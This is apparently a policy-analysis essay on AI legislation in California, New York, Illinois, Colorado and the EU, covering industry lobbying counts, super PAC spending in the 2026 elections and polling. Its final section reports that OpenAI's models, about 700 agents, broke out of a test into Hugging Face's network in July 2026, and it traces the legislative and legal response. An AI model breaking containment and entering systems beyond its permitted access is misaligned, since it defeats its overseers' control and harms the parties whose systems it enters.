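Opponents warned about innovation or cost in all seven fights, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the warning would not have changed anyone's estimate. Only the argument that the evidence was thin might have been more informative, because opponents seem to have pressed it harder against SB 1047 than against SB 53, but that is a single comparison.

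A developer's support looks more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic or both backed the final versions of the California, New York and Illinois bills, and all three passed. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified approval, and no leading developer campaigned for AB 1018 or Colorado's original law. Three successes out of three are still weak evidence, because even if bills with a developer's support had only a 37% chance of passing, three in a row would pass about 5% of the time (0.37³).

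The cause could also run the other way, since developers may support a bill once legislators have removed what they disliked, or once it is clearly going to pass. Both companies supported New York's law after its ban on risky releases had been removed.

Seven cases would be few even if each had nothing to do with the others, and these are closely connected. New York and Illinois copied California, the same companies lobbied in every state, and legislators in one place watched what happened in the last. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective number of cases:

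effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between their results, from 0 (unconnected) to 1 (identical). Nobody knows r for these laws. If it were 0.5, the seven cases would provide only as much evidence as 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, independent cases.

### The growth of AI lobbying

The number of people making the arguments might distinguish the winners from the losers if the arguments themselves do not. In *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) used federal disclosures to count everyone who had lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in a year.

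| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Many clients hire the same lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of these pairings.

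They conclude that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their numbers don't show this, because Congress passed no general AI law in 2021 or 2022 either, when there were about a third as many lobbyists. Lobbying could still have blocked a law that legislators would otherwise have passed after ChatGPT made AI famous. But the same lobbyists failed to get what many of their clients wanted most, a federal bar on state laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Neither the industry nor its opponents have passed their bills in Congress, which suggests that the industry benefits from the status quo advantage.

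The totals also include lobbyists for hospitals, film companies and weapons makers, many of whom spent most of their time on other subjects. A lobbyist who asked for AI research funding counts the same as one who tried to stop a safety law.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, add up the spending that companies declare in the EU's lobbying register. By their count, the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The EU adopted the AI Act when spending was lower and proposed to postpone it when spending was higher, which is what one would expect if lobbying money influenced policy. But this compares only two points, and the figures cover all digital policy, not just AI.

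### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

The AI industry also tried to influence who would make the laws. In August 2025 investors and executives started Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). It wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

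The biggest fight between the super PACs Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have changed who takes the seat but not how its holder will vote on AI.

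Other legislators may still have taken the campaign against Bores as a warning. A state senator who wants to run for Congress could decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would ever know. Illinois is slight evidence against this, since its legislators passed their bill with hardly any opposition only weeks before the New York primary. But OpenAI supported that bill, which was modelled partly on the law Bores had written, while its president, Brockman, was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Brockman gave as a private person, and his views on policy may differ from the company's.

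The November results are easy to misread because super PACs improve their record by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate of about 91% is therefore little evidence of whether its money changed anything.

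Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups favourable to the industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

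Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", because Republicans it had supported also lost. In Florida it spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whichever AI network had backed him. Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

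### Party control and public opinion

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all four states in the table, which may help explain why these states passed AI laws while a Republican Congress did not. Party control cannot explain why the same Democratic governor vetoed one bill and signed the next, or why Colorado's Democratic legislature repealed much of its own law. Party loyalty was also weaker than it is on climate. Governor Polis of Colorado supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have stopped his own state's law, and no Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315.

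Polls don't explain the legislative outcomes any better, because most people wanted regulation whatever legislators did. TechEquity found that 70% of Californians support strong laws to make AI safe, yet AB 1018 stalled there. Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a poll for a group that supported the bill found that 78% of American voters favoured it. The California Chamber of Commerce polled Californians and found 28% in favour. The Chamber's question described new bureaucracy and costs to small companies, while the question in the supporters' poll described protection from disasters. The 50-point gap shows that the way a bill is described can change what people tell a pollster when they have hardly heard of it.

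By 2026 voters had strong opinions about AI data centres. Stan reports that they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this opposition with helping to decide key races. People living near a planned data centre worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and a legislator who wins by opposing one has no particular reason to care about model audits. Public attention to data centres may therefore not bring more attention to other AI issues.

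### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Opponents of safety laws had for years called this sort of event hypothetical. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in.

The break-in came too late to explain any of the laws in the table. Illinois legislators had voted in May, and Colorado legislators had voted to weaken their law the same month. The break-in also did not stop the EU's postponement, which took effect on July 27, but the delayed duties concern matters like hiring and credit, which have little to do with keeping an AI agent inside a test.

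The break-in did change what senators were willing to propose. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stricter draft than the House's June version. It included a duty of care, which California and Colorado had given up, and a power to block unsafe models. The negotiators still planned to override state laws. The break-in had weakened the argument that the evidence was thin, but not the argument against a patchwork of state laws, since a model's escape has no bearing on whether fifty sets of rules are too many. If anything, the industry's wish for a single rule gave senators something to offer in return for a strict one.

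As of early December, Congress had passed neither version. The companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord and promised to hire auditors, so the most visible federal result of the incident was a form of self-regulation. Congress may still pass a law, since it passed the Dodd-Frank Act almost two years after the 2008 crash. But the break-in killed nobody, and most voters lost nothing from it.

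Courts may move sooner. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to people who used ChatGPT, and eight more states filed similar suits in October. California's lawsuit of November 16 is about the break-in, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To prove that, its lawyers will probably have to show what OpenAI knew about the risk before the test began, and they can demand the company's internal records, as Minnesota's lawyers did with the cigarette makers.
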